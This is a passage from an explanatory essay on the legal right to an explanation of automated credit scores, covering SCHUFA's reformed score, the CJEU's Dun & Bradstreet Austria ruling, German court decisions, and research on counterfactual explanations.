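SCHUFA started to change its score before the law required it to. Its old system used more than 250 criteria and produced six separate scores for different industries (Blasek, *Umbruch in der Score-Welt?*, 2025). Critics had long called it a "black box" (ntv, *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*, 2026). In April 2025 the company announced a replacement with twelve criteria. Each criterion carries a published number of points, which are added up to give the score. SCHUFA introduced the new method on 17 March 2026 (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*).

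Consumers can now work out their new score and see which criterion lost them the most points. OQ spent years in court trying to get this kind of information about her old score. SCHUFA's promise to publish the new calculation in full helped her case, because the Wiesbaden judges saw no plausible reason for it to keep the old one so secret.

Blasek lists the black-box criticism, the CJEU's case law and the draft of section 37a among the reasons for SCHUFA's change of course. OQ's complaint led to the first SCHUFA judgment, which prompted the draft, so her case probably helped change the company's practice through the ruling and the threat of legislation, even though she had not received an adequate explanation. The change only benefits people whose lender uses the new score, and it is unclear how many lenders have switched. Someone refused credit on the basis of a special model like TeamBank's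 learns little from SCHUFA's published points.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22(1), the provision on which the SCHUFA judgment rests. The new text would list the conditions under which firms may make automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

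The argument for the change is that it would make the law more certain. A bank employee could always process a small loan application by hand, so on a strict reading full automation is never "necessary" for the contract and the exception never applies. Digital rights groups objected to losing the prohibition, but a text that permits automated decisions only under listed conditions would still forbid all others. The bigger practical loss would be that firms would no longer be under pressure to justify deciding without a human.

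The "draws strongly" test would probably still apply, since the proposal changes when a firm may automate a decision but does not settle what counts as one. A credit agency would then still have to give an explanation, but could more easily show that its scoring was lawful.

The change may never happen. The member states appeared to have dropped it by March 2026, and nothing indicates that the wording of Article 22 had changed by December.

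## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

After the SCHUFA judgment, a credit agency could owe someone an explanation of their score, but it was still unclear what that explanation had to contain. The CJEU addressed this question in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian phone customer identified as CK.

### A final ruling that changed nothing

A mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, claiming that the information was a trade secret.

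The company had told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the court held that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, the company had two weeks to provide the information or adequately explain why it could not. The ruling was final, but the company sent her nothing more.

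CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. In January 2020 the city refused because it thought the company had already told her enough. The Vienna court later pointed out that the city had no power to decide this, since its job was only to enforce the ruling.

The Vienna court also thought that the little information CK had been given was very probably false. The score the company disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with her being refused a contract costing €10 a month.

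To enforce the ruling, the court had to specify exactly what the company must do, with a daily penalty if it failed. It appointed a university professor as an expert, who set out a minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value the company had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as the ages at which the value changes

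The expert also wanted a way to check that the formula was the one the company had actually used. The company would have to list at least 100 other scores calculated by the same method around the same time, and document how it had reached all of them, or at least 25 chosen by the court. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the company's systems.

This much disclosure is closer to an audit than an explanation. It would probably have revealed a false answer, but few phone customers could have used the information themselves, and it involved other people's data. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether Article 15(1)(h) required it.

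### The ruling of 27 February 2025

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU started with the word "meaningful". The emphasis is on usefulness or relevance in some language versions of the GDPR and on importance in others, and the English and German words can also mean easy to understand. The court decided that all these meanings apply together. A firm must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result.

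The person must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and, as the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds, how it used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A firm also cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is too complicated. American regulators once took a similar view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 and 2023 that they could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining its decisions. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit.

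The CJEU held that a complex formula alone is not an explanation, but it did not prohibit disclosing one. It cited the 2017 guidelines, under which firms do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Much of the expert's list could still belong in a good explanation, particularly CK's data and the value of each factor.

The court also suggested that the Vienna court could find a simpler method sufficient, namely telling CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the scholars who denied in 2017 that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, proposed it with Russell that same year.

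The ruling gives people less help in checking whether an explanation is true. The CJEU did not include the expert's comparison scores in the right to an explanation. It held that CK could check her data under the ordinary right of access, and that she could see the profile the phone operator had actually received if it differed from the one she had been shown. The company would then have to explain the difference. The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, but people will rarely be able to detect one. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the company had given her an implausibly good score.

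### Who decides what is secret

Austrian law excluded the right of access, as a rule, whenever an answer would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a supervisory authority or court must balance the interests in each case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

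This helps claimants, because the firm no longer decides whether its own reason for refusing is valid. But the ruling does not make clear whether a firm must submit the information as soon as it refuses a request or only once the person complains. The Vienna court had also asked what procedural rights CK would keep if only the judge could see the material, and the CJEU did not specify any. She could lose because of a document she is not allowed to read. The authority or court must also be able to understand the material, and the Vienna court had needed a professor even to work out what to ask for.

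### The aftermath in Austria

Two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the financial services branch of the Austrian Economic Chamber. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably no longer be enough, that firms had to explain the individual's own case, and that it could fine those that did not comply. noyb (2025), a privacy organisation, published a decision in which the authority found that a credit agency had breached Articles 14, 15 and 22 by automatically calculating a man's risk score and passing it on without explaining it.

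Another Austrian claimant still had difficulty obtaining an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019, and he asked the credit agency about it in April 2021. A lower court ruled in his favour because such scores are generally decisive when customers want to pay by invoice or in instalments. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had used the score to make a concrete decision about him. The mere possibility of such a decision was not enough, because Article 15(1)(h) is linked to Article 22.

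By February 2022 the company had given CK nothing since the 2019 ruling. No later decision on her case appears to be public, and it is not known what she finally received. More than five years passed between her final court victory and the CJEU's judgment on what that victory entitled her to.

### One score, explained three ways

An invented example shows how much depends on the form of the explanation. Suppose a credit agency gives phone customers a value between 0 and 100 for each of four factors, and the score is the average. The phone company accepts anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant has these values:

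| Factor | Her data | Her value | Values for other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 29 | 40 | 70 from age 30, 90 from age 45 |
| Postcode | Many defaults | 30 | 60 with average defaults, 90 with few |
| Time at address | 18 months | 50 | 60 from two years |
| Payment record | No unpaid debts | 100 | 40 with one unpaid debt, 0 with more |

Her score is (40 + 30 + 50 + 100) / 4 = 55, so the company refuses her.

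The agency could truthfully tell a customer who was refused a contract that it gave equal weighting to her age, postcode, time at address and payment record. She could then check those four pieces of data and object to the use of postcodes in general, but she couldn't tell which factor led to the refusal. She might also wrongly conclude that all four matter equally. A different postcode could raise her score by 15 points, while a longer time at her address could add only 2.5. The expert in CK's case therefore wanted the intervals as well as the formula.

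If the agency sends her the full formula and the table, she can recalculate the 55 and spot an arithmetic mistake or a wrong value. The CJEU objected to complex formulas, so it would probably accept one this simple if it came with a sentence or two of explanation. If the formula had hundreds of interacting inputs, she could do very little with it.

The agency could also tell her what would have reversed the refusal: "We would have accepted you if you had been 30, or if your postcode had an average number of defaults. Two years at your address would not have been enough." Either of the first two changes gives 62.5, and the last gives 57.5. She could then argue that she has always paid her bills and that the company is refusing her because of her neighbours. If she is really 31 and the agency has her date of birth wrong, she would know that correcting it should get her the contract.

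However, she cannot recalculate anything from this statement and has to trust that it is true. The agency also chooses which changes to mention. If it mentions only her age, she will never learn that a different postcode would have made the same difference. The best answer for her would list both the changes and her four values, which would fit on one page.

### Germany's Federal Court of Justice applies the standard

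The four SCHUFA cases that the German Federal Court of Justice decided on 21 October 2026 (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25) concerned letters that SCHUFA had sent in 2023. According to Rijo's account of the written judgments, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026), each letter contained the claimant's stored data, a table of the scores SCHUFA had passed on in the previous twelve months, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, use of credit or length of credit history. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, adds that the claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had worked out these rough ratings and combined them, which it had not told them.

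SCHUFA won all four appeals. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden, which had ruled against SCHUFA in October 2025, must now examine whether each score was decisive for a firm's dealings with the claimant. The claimants must also reword two of their requests, which the Federal Court of Justice found too vague.

The court's reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. Where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse with a general claim that this would reveal its algorithm. In 2014, under pre-GDPR law, the same court had treated SCHUFA's weighting as a trade secret. SCHUFA could presumably still withhold a particular detail if a court found good reason for it. But the new standard is close to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's order that Uber disclose factors and weights, and it requires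 more than a statement of which changes would have helped.

The court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. According to Rijo, it named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof of this from consumers. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, explains that if SCHUFA sends a firm a score and the firm refuses the contract shortly afterwards, the court now presumes that the score was the reason. Claimants no longer need to obtain a bank's internal documents. The Austrian mail-order customer would still have had to show that the company refused him something, but a presumption like this would have helped him prove that the score led to the refusal.

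Hubrig nevertheless calls the judgments a fatal turn, because people get a detailed explanation only after a score has harmed them. She would prefer citizens to have a right to examine scoring before it excludes them. This is a fair criticism of the law, but perhaps less so of the court, since the Austrian judges read Article 15(1)(h) the same way. Germany's new section 37a may go further.

In the judgments, the court also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers SCHUFA's "base score", a percentage that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. If no lender receives the base score, no lender can have relied on it to refuse anyone. The doubt makes legal sense, but it means SCHUFA may not have to explain the score people know best. People also can't learn much from a good base score about the score a bank saw, much as CK couldn't learn from her excellent score why the phone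 operator had refused her.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The CJEU wants explanations to help people contest decisions. Several papers published in 2026 question whether the usual technical methods can do this.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from changing one's circumstances to get a better decision. Someone who pays off a debt to qualify for a loan accepts that the refusal was right, while someone who contests the refusal needs evidence that it was wrong.

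Freiesleben and colleagues describe a lender that estimates, from recorded data, the probability that an applicant will repay, and accepts everyone above a threshold. The lender can wrongly reject an applicant in two ways. She might in fact have repaid, which nobody can know at the time. Or her true data might justify a probability above the threshold, but a poor model or a data error puts her below it. They argue that counterfactuals and similar methods cannot establish that either mistake occurred. At most, combined with common sense, these methods can show that the model goes wrong somewhere near her case.

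Suppose the agency tells the 29-year-old applicant that it would have accepted her if she had had an unpaid debt. That would be absurd, and it would show that something is wrong with the model. But the mistake might be that the model would accept her with the debt, in which case the agency could fix the model and still refuse her.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by the lender's own standards, should overturn a decision. The lender may have used wrong data about the applicant, or ignored facts that would have changed the result, such as ten years of punctual phone payments. The third kind is evidence that other, equally well-supported models give a different result for her. The researchers argue that EU law already gives people some rights to this evidence. An applicant can find the first two kinds herself, and a counterfactual can show her which data to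 check. But only the firm can realistically test whether other models give a different result, and none of the courts in these cases ordered a firm to do so.

Another objection concerns LIME and SHAP, two common tools for explaining complex models. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that anyone who challenges their output is challenging an approximation of the model, and that small changes in the data can produce very different explanations of the same prediction. This is a serious problem for firms with complex models, because the CJEU requires them to explain the procedure they actually applied. It matters less for a simple points score, which needs no approximation, and it doesn't apply in the same way to counterfactuals, which a firm can test by running the changed data through the model itself.

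Defenders of counterfactual explanations think the weaknesses of these explanations can be at least partly fixed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who follows the bank's advice, but the advice no longer holds because she is now two years older. The paper proposes adding a card that states whether the advice stays valid when other data change, and whether making a larger change than advised still helps. This is a sensible requirement, though it mainly helps people who want to reapply.

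*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) is closer to what CK needed. It accepts that counterfactuals are easy to produce without the firm opening up its model, but doubts that they often give people sufficient grounds to have a decision revoked. It proposes letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. The 29-year-old could then ask about her postcode even if the agency had mentioned only her age. Firms would probably object that this reveals too much. If the agency answered with scores, as few as seven well-chosen questions would show her what every alternative in the table was worth.
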